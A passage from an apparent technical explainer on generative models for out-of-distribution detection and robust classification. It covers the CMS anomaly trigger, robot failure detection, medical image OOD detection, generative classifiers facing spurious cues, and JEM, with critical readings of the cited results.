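$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{8}\big(\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2-1-\log\sigma_i^2\big) .$$

The detection score keeps only the part that depends on the means, without the factor of one half:

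$$s(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{8}\mu_i^2 .$$

If all eight means are 0.5, the score is 2. If one mean is 3 and the others are 0, the score is 9. The divergence term penalizes means far from zero, so the encoder should keep them small for common events and use large values only where they improve the reconstruction enough. However, training does not guarantee that a foreign event will have large means. The deployed encoder has 2,187 parameters and uses 4.3% of the chip's lookup tables. The CMS Collaboration reports its latency as 50 nanoseconds, or two clock cycles.

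### From a permitted rate to a threshold

The developers set the threshold according to how many events CMS is willing to record. To keep 1,000 of 40 million events a second, for example, they would choose the score exceeded by one in 40,000 zero-bias events, a false-positive rate of 0.0025%. A rate of 5% would select two million events a second, twenty times as many as the entire Level-1 trigger passes on.

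AXOL1TL runs with several thresholds at once. Events above the medium threshold are stored in reduced form, while those above the very tight one are fully reconstructed. The table combines the target rates that Quinnan lists with the CMS Collaboration's counts for 2024. Unique events are those that no other Level-1 algorithm selected.

| Threshold | Target, events per second | Recorded, millions | Unique, millions | Unique share |
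|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 200 | 4,216 | 738 | 17.5% |
| Tight | 100 | 2,617 | 318 | 12.2% |
| Very tight | 10 | 948 | 48 | 5.0% |

The targets probably refer to unique events, because the unique counts follow them much more closely than the totals do. The unique share falls as the threshold rises. The CMS Collaboration's *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (2026) suggests that this happens because the detector gives higher scores to events with many objects and high energy, which the 141 purpose-built algorithms usually select anyway. The highest-scoring events are therefore the least likely to be ones that CMS would otherwise have missed.

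The same preference makes the detector sensitive to collider conditions. Many protons can collide in a single crossing, which is called pileup. More pileup means more objects and more energy, so the detection score rises even though the physics is unchanged. Because the threshold is so far out in the tail, a small change can greatly increase the number of events that pass. Suppose the eight means are independent and follow the same Gaussian centered at zero, with a threshold that one event in 40,000 exceeds. If every mean grows by 10%, about twelve times as many events pass.

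CMS therefore has to monitor the score distributions continuously and retrain the network periodically. According to the CMS note, the rate-controlled thresholds make it viable to operate the network in a live detector. Ding (2025) proposes in *RL-Driven Anomaly Detection for Adaptive Trigger Menus at the LHC* that a reinforcement-learning system adjust trigger thresholds as conditions change, to keep the background rate stable.

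According to *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* (Giacalone, 2026), the version introduced in 2025 replaced the encoder-only score with the squared reconstruction error. It also added a network that extracts features before the autoencoder, which now has to reconstruct only a short vector of those features. At the same total rate, the new version keeps a larger share of most simulated signals than the old one did. ATLAS, another experiment at the collider, has deployed an anomaly trigger called GELATO, which runs only an encoder at the first stage, as the older version did. At that stage, GELATO was selecting one event a second, against a target of 500.

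### What the trigger has found

Before deployment, the developers tested AXOL1TL on simulated signals. In one, a Higgs boson decays into two hypothetical particles, each of which decays into a pair of bottom quarks. Adding AXOL1TL at a rate of 1,000 events a second was expected to increase the share of these decays that the trigger keeps by 46%.

In the real data, pairs of muons from the selected events show clear peaks at the masses of two known particles, the J/ψ and the Z boson. Relative to zero-bias data, the selection enriches the rarer Z more strongly than the J/ψ. This shows that AXOL1TL preferentially selects events from at least some rare processes, but CMS does not present the result as a search for new particles. *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (Vami, 2026) describes a search of the recorded events as the next step. AXOL1TL has run in a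 live experiment and saved events that CMS would have lost, but nobody yet knows whether any of them contain new physics.

CMS draws its conclusions from large samples, so one flagged event would settle little. Vami describes a separate search that used ordinary recorded data from 2016 to 2018. Five anomaly detectors each kept the most unusual 1% of events with two energetic jets, and the physicists looked for a bump in the distribution of the jets' combined mass. False alarms form a smooth background in this distribution, while a new particle would add events around one mass. The search can therefore work even if only a small share of alarms are correct, as long as the background is well understood.

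Two of the five detectors used generative models in ways that avoid the problems of using density alone. One, a variational autoencoder, scored jets by reconstruction error. It would have flagged high-mass events merely for being rare, so the physicists made its threshold depend on mass. The other, CATHODE, fitted a normalizing flow to events outside a chosen mass window and used it to generate the ordinary events expected inside. A classifier then learned to distinguish the real events in the window from the generated ones, which amounts to estimating the ratio of their densities.

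None of the five found an excess above three standard deviations, and the largest was 2.9. In tests with simulated signals, all five were more sensitive than a search without anomaly detection but less sensitive than one designed for the particular signal.

### Conformal thresholds for robots

A robot that learns by imitation has many recordings of success and usually none of failure. In *FAIL-Detect*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, treat failure as an OOD problem. They fit a flow-matching model to the robot's observations during successful demonstrations. An observation $O$ combines features of the camera images with the state of the robot, 274 to 6,732 numbers in all. The network $f$ learns the direction from an observation to random Gaussian noise $Z$ at every point on the line between them:

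$$f\big(O+s(Z-O),\,s\big)\approx Z-O , \qquad 0\le s\le 1 .$$

For a new observation, the detector takes a single step from $s=0$ and measures the squared length of the result:

$$\hat Z = O + f(O,0), \qquad \text{detection score} = \|\hat Z\|^2 .$$

Xu and colleagues reason that $\hat Z$ resembles a draw from a standard Gaussian if the observation is familiar, so a long $\hat Z$ means low likelihood. Their training formula implies something slightly different, because at $s=0$ the network's only input is $O$, which carries no information about the noise. Its best prediction is therefore $-O$, and $\hat Z$ should be zero. A large $\hat Z$ then indicates that the network makes errors on this kind of observation. The method is closer to measuring prediction error than density, which may be why it avoids estimating the hard part of a flow's likelihood.

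The team used conformal prediction, which sets thresholds from calibration examples, to turn the detection score into an alarm. In the simplest case, each run has one score, and the threshold is the highest score from, say, 19 successful calibration runs. A new successful run is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the threshold. This holds for any distribution of scores, but the runs must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Runs in a new environment are generally not exchangeable with the calibration runs.

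A robot's score also changes during a run, since lifting an object looks different from placing it. FAIL-Detect therefore builds a threshold that varies with time:

1. Average the scores of one group of successful runs at each time step $t$ to get $\mu_t$, and choose a width $w_t$ for the normal variation.
2. For each run in a second group, find the largest value of $(\text{score}_t-\mu_t)/w_t$ over the whole run.
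3. Set $h$ at the 95th percentile of these values.
4. During a new run, raise an alarm as soon as the score exceeds $\mu_t + h\,w_t$.

(In the paper's appendix, the difference in step 2 has the opposite sign, apparently by mistake.) The 5% limit on false alarms applies to the whole run, not to each moment separately, because step 2 reduces each run to one number. The limit does not apply to missed failures.

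The guarantee also requires at least 19 successful runs for a 5% limit on false alarms, but some of the hardware experiments had only 12 to 18 for step 3. With 12, even a threshold at the highest value guarantees only a limit of 1 in 13, or 7.7%.

### Accuracy and delay on the robots

The team tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks, such as placing a square nut on a peg, and on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel or wiped up a spill. To create shifts in simulation, they raised the camera by 10 cm during a run. On the real robot, they crumpled the towel and added a blue spatula to the table for the folding task, and replaced the usual white or gray towel with a green one for the spill.

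Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes accepted, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot, where guessing would give 50%. These averages use whichever detection score worked best in each setting, which a developer could not know in advance. The flow-based score was most often the best. If a detector caught 76% of failures and accepted 76% of successes, and the robot failed in one run out of ten, about 26% of the alarms would be correct. Failures are common enough here that the base rate lowers this share less than in the opening example.

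An alarm is of little use after the robot has dropped the object. The flow-based score generally raised the alarm within the time an average successful run takes. A competing method, STAC, generates 256 plans at every step and checks whether successive plans agree. On the nut task, successful runs took 151 steps on average, but STAC's average detection time was 352 steps. Giving STAC a time-varying threshold reduced the detection time to 119 steps and doubled its weighted accuracy from 0.38 to 0.76. This measure gives more weight to the rarer outcome. The flow-based score took 0.04 seconds to compute at each step, while STAC took 1.45 seconds.

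The thresholds still worked after the simulated camera moved, but not when the real robot started under unfamiliar conditions. Most methods did worse there with thresholds from ordinary runs, and some flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. Calibrating on successful runs from the new setting helped, but an operator would first have to collect those runs. Xu and colleagues point out that many of the successes were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved an alarm. Alternatively, the detector may have responded correctly to an unfamiliar scene that did not prevent the robot from finishing its task.

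These experiments are closer to real use than comparing stored datasets, because a physical robot produced the failures. But they measured only whether alarms matched the outcome of a run, not whether stopping the robot or calling a person after an alarm would have prevented damage.

### Diffusion trajectories on medical images

Finding rare diseases is an obvious use for a detector that needs only healthy examples. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (Abdi, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) adapts DiffPath's idea of following an image's path towards noise instead of reconstructing the image. Its version takes five steps and fits a density to the detection scores of familiar images.

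The tests used six public datasets, with images resized to 128 × 128 pixels. In the near-OOD tests, the foreign images came from held-out classes of the same dataset, such as X-rays showing pneumonia when the familiar X-rays were healthy. In the far-OOD tests, they came from the other datasets. The table gives AUROCs for Glow's likelihood, a diffusion model that reconstructs images, and the trajectory method.

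| Familiar images | Glow, near | Reconstruction, near | Trajectory, near | Glow, far | Reconstruction, far | Trajectory, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 0.339 | 0.842 | 0.896 | 0.454 | 0.860 | 0.956 |
| Skin lesions | 0.539 | 0.748 | 0.773 | 0.237 | 0.660 | 0.991 |
| Colon tissue | 0.640 | 0.834 | 0.921 | 0.331 | 0.914 | 0.966 |
| Kidney cells | 0.650 | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.999 |
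| Chest X-rays, pneumonia | 0.557 | 0.826 | 0.868 | 0.512 | 0.728 | 1.000 |
| Chest images, COVID-19 | 0.654 | 0.672 | 0.893 | 0.090 | 0.682 | 0.707 |

Glow's likelihood also reversed on medical images, most severely in the far-OOD test on the COVID-19 dataset. The trajectory method was much better on average, but its far-OOD results have little bearing on diagnosis, because hospitals rarely need a neural network to tell a chest X-ray from a blood sample. Its average near-OOD AUROC of 0.833 is more relevant. If the detection scores were Gaussian with equal variances, a detector with that AUROC would catch about 39% of OOD images at a 5% false-positive rate. For a disease that affects one patient in 1,000, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

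The method took 55 milliseconds per image on an H100 graphics card, compared with 940 for the reconstruction method. The results in the table came from only two diffusion models, one trained on colon tissue for the color datasets and one on kidney cells for the grayscale ones. On blood cells, the colon-tissue model reached 0.896, slightly more than a model trained on blood cells (0.886) and far more than one trained on ImageNet (0.597). A model trained on all the color datasets together scored only 0.775, so more varied training data did not help.

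Abdi and colleagues measured how well their detector separated stored datasets, but did not test it in a hospital. The detector gives one number for the whole image and does not mark the suspicious area, so a radiologist would have to search for the reason behind each alarm, including the many false ones.

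## Classifying with a generative model when spurious cues fail

A detector that flags an unfamiliar input leaves a person to work out what the input shows. The alternative is a classifier that stays accurate when the data change. Classifiers often fail at this because they have learned a spurious feature, a cue that correlates with the label in training but may not elsewhere. In the Waterbirds benchmark, a classifier must distinguish waterbirds from landbirds in photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds in the training set appear over water, so the background predicts the label well there but is misleading when a waterbird appears over land. The bird itself is the core feature, which correlates with the label under every shift considered. Benchmarks of this kind group examples by label and spurious feature, and report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group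 where the classifier does worst.

Ordinary classifiers are discriminative, meaning they directly learn the probability $p(y \mid x)$ of a label $y$ given an input $x$. Their training can stall once a shortcut works. If the network gives the correct class a probability $p$, the usual loss is $-\log p$, and its gradient with respect to that class's logit has size $1-p$, which is 0.5 at $p = 0.5$ but only 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. Once the background alone makes the network confident about most training pictures, those pictures contribute little to learning about birds, and the network can memorize the few exceptions.

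Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tried the opposite approach. A generative classifier models the inputs of each class and applies Bayes' rule:

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(x \mid y)\,p(y) .$$

Classifying with a generative model goes back at least to Ronald Fisher's discriminant analysis of 1936. A network that models $p(x \mid y)$ has to account for the whole image, so it cannot learn only the background. A plain image may have a high likelihood under every class, which is a problem for density-based detectors, but the effect cancels when a classifier compares the classes on the same image.

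### From denoising errors to a label

For images, Li, Kumar and Pathak trained a diffusion model that receives the class label along with the noisy image. It classifies a new image in four steps:

1. Compress the image with an encoder from 256 × 256 pixels to a grid of 32 × 32 positions with four values each.
2. Add random noise $\varepsilon$ to obtain a noisy version $x_t$.
3. Have the network predict the noise once under each class label.
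4. Repeat with other noise patterns, average the squared errors for each class and choose the class with the lowest average.

The average error stands in for the log-likelihood:

$$\log p_\theta(x \mid y) \approx -\,\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon,t}\big\|\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,y)-\varepsilon\big\|^2 + \text{constant} .$$

*Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method and showed that it works much better if every class is tested with the same noise patterns. (The paper's formula omits the minus sign, but its procedure correctly picks the class with the lowest error.) Suppose three patterns give errors of 0.90, 1.30 and 1.00 under "waterbird" and 0.92, 1.33 and 1.01 under "landbird". The errors vary by about 0.4 between patterns, which would hide the average difference of 0.02 between classes if each class had its own patterns.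 With shared patterns, "waterbird" has the lower error on all three.

The text version uses an autoregressive language model. Each training text begins with a special token for its class, so the prediction of every later token can depend on the class. To classify a new text, the model computes the text's probability after each class token and selects the class that makes the text most probable.

### Results on five benchmarks

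Besides Waterbirds, the experiments covered four datasets. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair, and gender is the spurious feature because few men in the dataset are blond. Camelyon17 and CivilComments are the lymph-node slides and the online comments from *WILDS*, and FMoW contains satellite images from different regions and years. "Shifted" in the table means accuracy at an unseen hospital for Camelyon17, accuracy in the worst region in later years for FMoW, and worst-group accuracy for the other datasets. All values are percentages.

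| Benchmark | Ordinary, ID | Ordinary, shifted | Best remedy, shifted | Generative, ID | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 32.2 | 32.9 | 96.8 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 | 50.5 | 68.9 | 91.2 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 98.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 | 27.5 | 31.8 | 62.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 | 53.3 | 58.1 | 79.8 | 61.4 |

The remedies are three discriminative methods meant to reduce reliance on spurious features. Two use a first network's mistakes to decide which examples a second network should focus on, and the third balances the classes. None of the methods in the table used information about which feature was spurious, and the team chose all settings by accuracy on in-distribution validation data. A developer who does not know what shift to expect would be in the same position.

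The generative classifier had the highest shifted accuracy on all five benchmarks, but its lead varied greatly. On CelebA, balancing the classes came within half a point of it. On CivilComments, its worst-group accuracy was 8.1 points higher than with ordinary training, but the share of in-distribution comments it misclassified was 20.2%, compared with 9.4%. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how harmful errors are in each group.

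The diffusion results also do not show how much accuracy varies between training runs, because the points plotted for each dataset are checkpoints from one run with default settings. This matters most on Camelyon17, where the team calls the results noisy. A generative model 5.5 times as large as another did significantly worse at the unseen hospital.

### Effective robustness

A classifier can do better under a shift simply because it is more accurate in general. Across many discriminative models, accuracy on shifted data rises predictably with in-distribution (ID) accuracy, so researchers fit a line to the relationship. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds the line's value at its ID accuracy. If models with 80% ID accuracy usually reach 50% on shifted data, one that reaches 60% has an effective robustness of 10 percentage points.

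Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues tested a classifier built from a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet. It correctly classified 79.1% of ImageNet images and 30.2% of ImageNet-A, a collection of hard-to-classify photographs. A vision transformer with higher ImageNet accuracy, 81.2%, reached only 20.8% on ImageNet-A. The team estimated the diffusion classifier's effective robustness at 15 to 25 points and believed it was the first method to achieve significant effective robustness without extra training data.

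However, the diffusion classifier had no such advantage on two other shifted versions of ImageNet. On ObjectNet, it scored 33.9%, while a ResNet-101 with lower ImageNet accuracy scored 39.1%. The diffusion classifier's advantage on ImageNet-A may come partly from how that dataset was made. Its creators picked photographs that a ResNet-50, a discriminative classifier, got wrong. Other discriminative models probably tend to make the same mistakes, so a generative classifier that makes different ones may score higher.

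In the newer experiments, Li, Kumar and Pathak found effective robustness on CelebA and CivilComments, and perhaps on Camelyon17. They also found it on Living-17 and Entity-30, two datasets of animals and objects where the test set contains different subtypes of each class from the training set. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative classifier was on the same line as the discriminative ones. The largest gain in the table, from 32.2% to 79.4% on Waterbirds, is therefore about what one would expect from a classifier whose ID accuracy had risen to 96.8%. The gain is still useful to a developer, but it suggests that the generative classifier learned more from the training set in general, rather than relying less on the background in particular.

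### Testing the explanation

Discriminative training may stall because the shortcut removes the gradient. To test this, Li, Kumar and Pathak measured gradients on CivilComments separately for majority examples and for a minority group, toxic comments about Black people. In the discriminative model, the majority gradient quickly vanished, while the minority gradient started high and later decayed. In the generative model, the two groups had similar gradients, which rose slightly throughout training.

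The measurement fits the explanation but does not prove it. A language model's gradient comes from predicting every word, and most words have little to do with toxicity. The team notes that some change to the model can always make a single text more probable, so the gradient would not reach zero even if the model had stopped learning about the label.

A second experiment bears on this more directly. The team trained the same language-model architecture with the class token at the end of each text instead of the beginning. The model then learns to predict the text without the label and the label from the text, which adds an unconditional objective $p(x)$ to ordinary classification. By the rules of probability, both orders describe the same joint distribution:

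$$p(x,y) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) .$$

| Training objective on CivilComments | ID accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $p(y \mid x)$ | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| $p(x)$ and $p(y \mid x)$ | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| $p(x \mid y)$ | 79.8% | 61.4% |

Training the model to predict the text as well as the label made no difference when the label came last. That model presumably kept receiving gradients from the text, so a lasting gradient cannot be enough by itself. Using the label to predict every word seems to be what matters. When the label comes last, the network can still predict it from a shortcut. The result does not rule out benefits from unconditional pretraining followed by separate training on labels, since this model learned both tasks together.

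Model size could also explain the difference, because the generative image models had 395 million parameters and a ResNet-50 has 26 million. Larger discriminative networks, up to ResNet-152, did not improve results on Waterbirds or Camelyon17, and on FMoW only the first increase in size helped. But ResNet-152 is still far smaller than the diffusion model, so the image comparison is not matched for size. The text comparison is better controlled, because all three models in the table above have the same architecture and number of parameters. In the main CivilComments results, the discriminative model was larger than the generative one (67 million parameters against 42 million).

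### A core feature, a cue and a thousand noise values

The team used a toy problem to work out when a generative classifier should perform better. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The core feature is Gaussian with mean $y$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The spurious cue equals $yB$ with probability 0.9 and $-yB$ otherwise, where $B$ is its size. Another 1,024 features contain only noise.

The generative method is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which fits a Gaussian to each class with a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$. It adds up the features with weights

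$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{+1}-\mu_{-1})$$

and predicts the sign of the sum. For independent features, each weight is the difference between the class means divided by the variance within a class. With $\sigma = 0.15$ and $B = 1$, the means of the core feature differ by 2 and its variance is 0.0225, so with enough data its weight is $2/0.0225 = 88.9$. The cue averages 0.8 in one class and −0.8 in the other, and its variance is $1-0.8^2 = 0.36$, so its weight is $1.6/0.36 = 4.4$.

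Now take an input with label $+1$ whose cue is misleading. LDA classifies it correctly if $88.9\,x_{\text{core}} > 4.4$, or $x_{\text{core}} > 0.05$. This nearly always holds because 0.05 is more than six standard deviations below the core feature's mean of 1, so the misleading cue hardly ever causes an error even though LDA gives it some weight.

If $\sigma$ rises to 0.6, the core weight falls to $2/0.36 = 5.6$ while the cue's weight stays at 4.4. The core feature must then exceed 0.8 to outweigh a misleading cue, so LDA classifies only 63% of inputs with a misleading cue correctly, compared with 99.9% of inputs with a correct cue. A classifier that ignored the cue would get 95% of both groups right. LDA's average accuracy is still higher, at 96%, because the cue is right nine times out of ten.

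Part of this loss comes from LDA's mistaken assumption that the cue is Gaussian. A model that correctly treated the cue as binary would give it a weight of $\log 9 = 2.2$ and get 84% of the misleading cases right. It would still use the cue, because the cue predicts the label in the training distribution. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, generative and discriminative training learn the same $p(y \mid x)$. The advantage of generative classifiers must therefore come from how they learn from limited data.

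Logistic regression without regularization, the discriminative method, relies more on the cue when the cue is larger. A straight line can separate this training set perfectly, so the method converges to the separating line with the widest margin, which favors features with large values. A cue of size 10 needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect as a cue of size 1. LDA reduces the weight tenfold for the larger cue, so the cue still contributes 4.4.

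The noise features let logistic regression rely on the cue and still fit the training data. In one experiment each had a variance of 0.36, so the 1,024 noise values in an input form a vector of length about $0.6 \times 32 = 19$. A small weight in the direction of that vector is enough to correct the training error on that input, but it doesn't help classify other inputs. Logistic regression put substantial weight on the cue until it had thousands of training examples, while LDA put almost none on it with as few as 16.

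Li, Kumar and Pathak then varied the size of the cue and the amount of noise, with 32 training examples. When the noise was strong, LDA was usually more accurate on both ID and minority inputs. When it was weak, logistic regression was more accurate on both. In between, logistic regression had the better ID accuracy and LDA the better minority accuracy. With $\sigma = 0.6$, LDA was less accurate on both in the setting where it had earlier done better. So LDA's advantage disappears if the core feature is unreliable, or if there is too little noise for logistic regression to overfit.

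The team matches its five real benchmarks to these regions, placing Waterbirds and FMoW in the first and CelebA and CivilComments in the mixed one. But it based each placement on which classifier had won, without measuring the noise or the reliability of the core features. The toy problem therefore offers a possible explanation of the results, but it does not yet predict which classifier will win on a new dataset.

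### Pretrained competitors and the cost of a prediction

Every classifier in the main comparison started from random weights, which is fair to both sides but unusual. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) follows the common practice of starting from pretrained networks, using ResNet-50 for images and the language model BERT for text. Such networks have already learned about birds and backgrounds from other data.

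*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) lists worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds of 91.6% for Group DRO and 92.3% for DFR, both with an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, compared with 79.4% for the generative classifier. Group DRO trains the network to reduce its loss on the worst group, so it needs a background label for every training image. DFR retrains the last layer on data balanced across groups and needs those labels only for the validation set. In Li, Kumar and Pathak's comparison, a version of DFR that balances only the classes scored 31.6% without pretraining or group labels. On this benchmark, a developer who has a pretrained network and can label the groups has better options than the generative classifier, although these figures do not separate the effect of pretraining from that of the labels.

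Li, Kumar and Pathak tested pretraining without group labels on CelebA. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet's 1.2 million labeled images did better than one trained from scratch, but its effective robustness was still far below the generative classifier's. They did not run this test on the other four benchmarks.

The generative image classifiers also used outside data, because the encoder that compressed the images was pretrained. When the team replaced it with a simple linear compression fitted to each dataset, accuracy at Camelyon17's unseen hospital rose from 90.8% to 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%. The loss of outside data may not explain that drop, since the linear compression may discard details that matter for recognizing birds. Even with the linear compression, the generative classifier did far better on Waterbirds than ordinary training, which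 reached 32.2%.

Training a generative classifier takes two to three days on one graphics card, but classifying images is the computationally demanding part. On the three image benchmarks with two classes, the method tests 100 noise patterns with each label, which takes 200 passes through the diffusion model. A ResNet is much smaller and needs only one pass. FMoW has more classes and requires 100 passes for each, plus 400 more for each of the five best candidates. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues needed about 1,000 seconds to classify one ImageNet image among 1,000 classes with Stable Diffusion, a large text-to-image model, even after dropping unlikely classes early. Classifying text takes modest computation because the language model needs only one pass per class.

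Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments are still used as benchmarks, including in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026), which sorts methods by whether they need group labels for training, validation or both. A search found no independent replications of the generative classifier's five results.

### Shape, texture and diffusion noise

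Large text-to-image models had already given some reason to expect generative classifiers to do well when spurious cues fail. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) tested these models on images whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a dog with the texture of a clock. They measured shape bias, the share of decisions that matched the shape among those that matched either the shape or the texture. It was 99% for the diffusion model Imagen, 93% for Stable Diffusion and 92% for Parti, an autoregressive model. People averaged 96%, and a standard ResNet-50 scored 21%.

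Diffusion-style noise alone can produce much of the preference for shape. When it was added to a ResNet-50's images in training and testing, the network's shape bias rose to 78%, even though the network remained discriminative. The noise probably works by hiding fine texture while leaving outlines visible. But the network's average accuracy on 17 sets of distorted images fell from 56% to 43%, so a preference for shape doesn't guarantee robustness.

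On the same 17 sets, Imagen reached 71% without being trained as a classifier, while ViT-22B, a very large discriminative model, reached 80%. The models differed in size and training data, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of generative training. Li, Kumar and Pathak provide better evidence of that effect because they trained both kinds of model on the same labeled datasets and found a benefit for text as well, where no diffusion noise is involved.

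### A label worth three bits

Earlier likelihood-based models had performed poorly as classifiers. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) trained a version of Glow with a separate Gaussian for each class. It classified 96.9% of MNIST digits correctly but only 56.8% of CIFAR-10 photographs.

They blamed the training objective. Knowing which of ten classes an image belongs to saves at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits when encoding it, while a CIFAR-10 photograph takes more than 10,000 bits under such a model. A network can therefore ignore the label almost entirely and still achieve nearly the best possible likelihood. Giving classification extra weight in training raised accuracy to 83.2%, and reserving part of $z$ for the class raised it to 84.0%, but both changes worsened the likelihood.

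Even the more accurate models assigned high likelihoods to images that mixed two classes. Fetaya and colleagues blended pairs of photographs from different classes and found that the blends had slightly higher average likelihoods than the originals. Every blend passed a threshold that accepted only 78.6% of real test photographs. On MNIST, however, likelihood dropped sharply for blends of two digits. When they placed the digits on CIFAR-10 backgrounds, the model still classified 98% correctly, but it again assigned higher likelihoods to blends than to real images. The background accounts for most of the information in such an image, and the label does little to predict the background.

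Attackers can exploit this with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a wrong prediction. One attack, which moves along the path between images of two classes, fooled the classifier and passed its likelihood threshold every time on CIFAR-10, but never did both on MNIST.

Diffusion classifiers may avoid part of the problem because they do not use the exact likelihood. The bound on the likelihood gives some noise levels far more weight than others. When Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues classified ImageNet images with that weighting instead of equal weights, accuracy fell from 79.1% to 74.0%. This supports the view that modeling the likelihood well and classifying well are partly different goals.

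*Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) used an ordinary diffusion model and no extra data to beat earlier methods at certified robustness to attack on small ImageNet images. Certified robustness is a guarantee that no alteration below a given size can change the prediction. However, Li, Kumar and Pathak cite evidence that resistance to such alterations does not carry over to distribution shift, so this result does little to show that the classifier would cope with a new hospital or background.

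### One network to classify and to detect

Since a generative classifier models the inputs of each class, adding up $p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$ over the classes gives the density $p(x)$ of the input itself. One model could then both classify an input and judge whether it is foreign. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, built such a model, called JEM, from an ordinary classifier. A classifier computes a number $f(x)[y]$ for each class and turns these numbers into probabilities. JEM also uses them to define a joint density:

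$$p_\theta(x,y) = \frac{e^{f(x)[y]}}{Z}, \qquad p_\theta(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_y e^{f(x)[y]} ,$$

where $Z$ is a constant that nobody can compute in practice but that cancels when comparing inputs. Suppose a network with two classes outputs 2 and 0 for one image, and 12 and 10 for another. The class probabilities are 88% and 12% both times, because only the difference matters. But the density of the second image is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times higher. Ordinary training leaves the overall level of the outputs undetermined, and JEM uses it to store the density.

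Training adds $\log p(x)$ to the usual classification objective. At each training step, the method creates artificial images by following the model's density uphill with added noise, then raises the density at real images and lowers it at the artificial ones. Each artificial image takes 20 sampling steps, so training is much slower than for a plain classifier. Training also often diverged, and the team had to restart it with other settings.

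JEM classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95.8% for a standard network of the same type. Most of that difference came from removing batch normalization, a component that makes a network's output depend on the other images in its batch. The standard network reached only 93.6% without it. On CIFAR-100, JEM was slightly less accurate than its standard counterpart, but its confidence matched its accuracy much better.

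The detection results were less clear. The table gives AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10. The gradient method flags images where the log-density changes rapidly.

| Detection score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, likelihood | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| JEM, density | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| JEM, gradient of log-density | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| JEM, confidence | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
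| Plain classifier, confidence | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 |

Glow's likelihood was typically higher for house numbers than for in-distribution images. JEM's density avoided this reversal, but it was a weaker detector than JEM's confidence on all three datasets. The plain classifier still did best on house numbers. Joint training therefore helped mainly by making the classifier's confidence better at detecting some kinds of out-of-distribution images, while the density added little.

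A successor from 2026, *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, varies the balance between JEM's generative and discriminative objectives. Shape bias rose steadily with the generative share, to nearly 0.7 in the best hybrids, well above a ResNet-50's but below Imagen's. Refining an image with a few of the model's sampling steps before classifying it raised shape bias further, as long as the generative share was at least 0.3.

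## Features learned by reconstructing the input

A generative classifier has to run its model at least once per class to label one input. It takes less compute to keep only the encoder of a generative model and train a small classifier on its features. An autoencoder learns these features without labels by reconstructing the whole input, so it can't meet its training objective by encoding only a cue that predicts the label.

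In *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022) compared the features learned by four autoencoders (a plain one and three kinds of VAE), an ordinary supervised network, and three joint-embedding networks. Joint-embedding networks learn to give similar features to two distorted versions of the same image, such as different crops with altered colors.

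### Separating faults of the features from faults of the classifier

Researchers usually test an encoder by freezing it and training a linear layer on its features with labeled training data. If accuracy then drops on shifted data, the cause is unclear. The features may lack the necessary information, or they may contain it but the linear layer relies on other information.

For example, each image in one of the team's datasets joins a handwritten digit to a photograph. In training, a zero always appears with a car and a one with an airplane, but in the shifted data the pairs are random. Even if the features describe both halves perfectly, a linear layer trained on the original pairs can classify them from the digit alone, so it doesn't need to use the photograph.

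Shi and colleagues therefore trained a second linear layer on a small labeled set of shifted images, leaving the encoder unchanged. Let $f$ be the encoder, $c_{\text{ID}}$ and $c_{\text{OOD}}$ the two linear layers, and $A$ the accuracy on ID or OOD test data. They measured

$$b = A_{\text{OOD}}(f,c_{\text{OOD}}) - A_{\text{OOD}}(f,c_{\text{ID}}), \qquad s = A_{\text{ID}}(f,c_{\text{ID}}) - A_{\text{OOD}}(f,c_{\text{OOD}}) .$$

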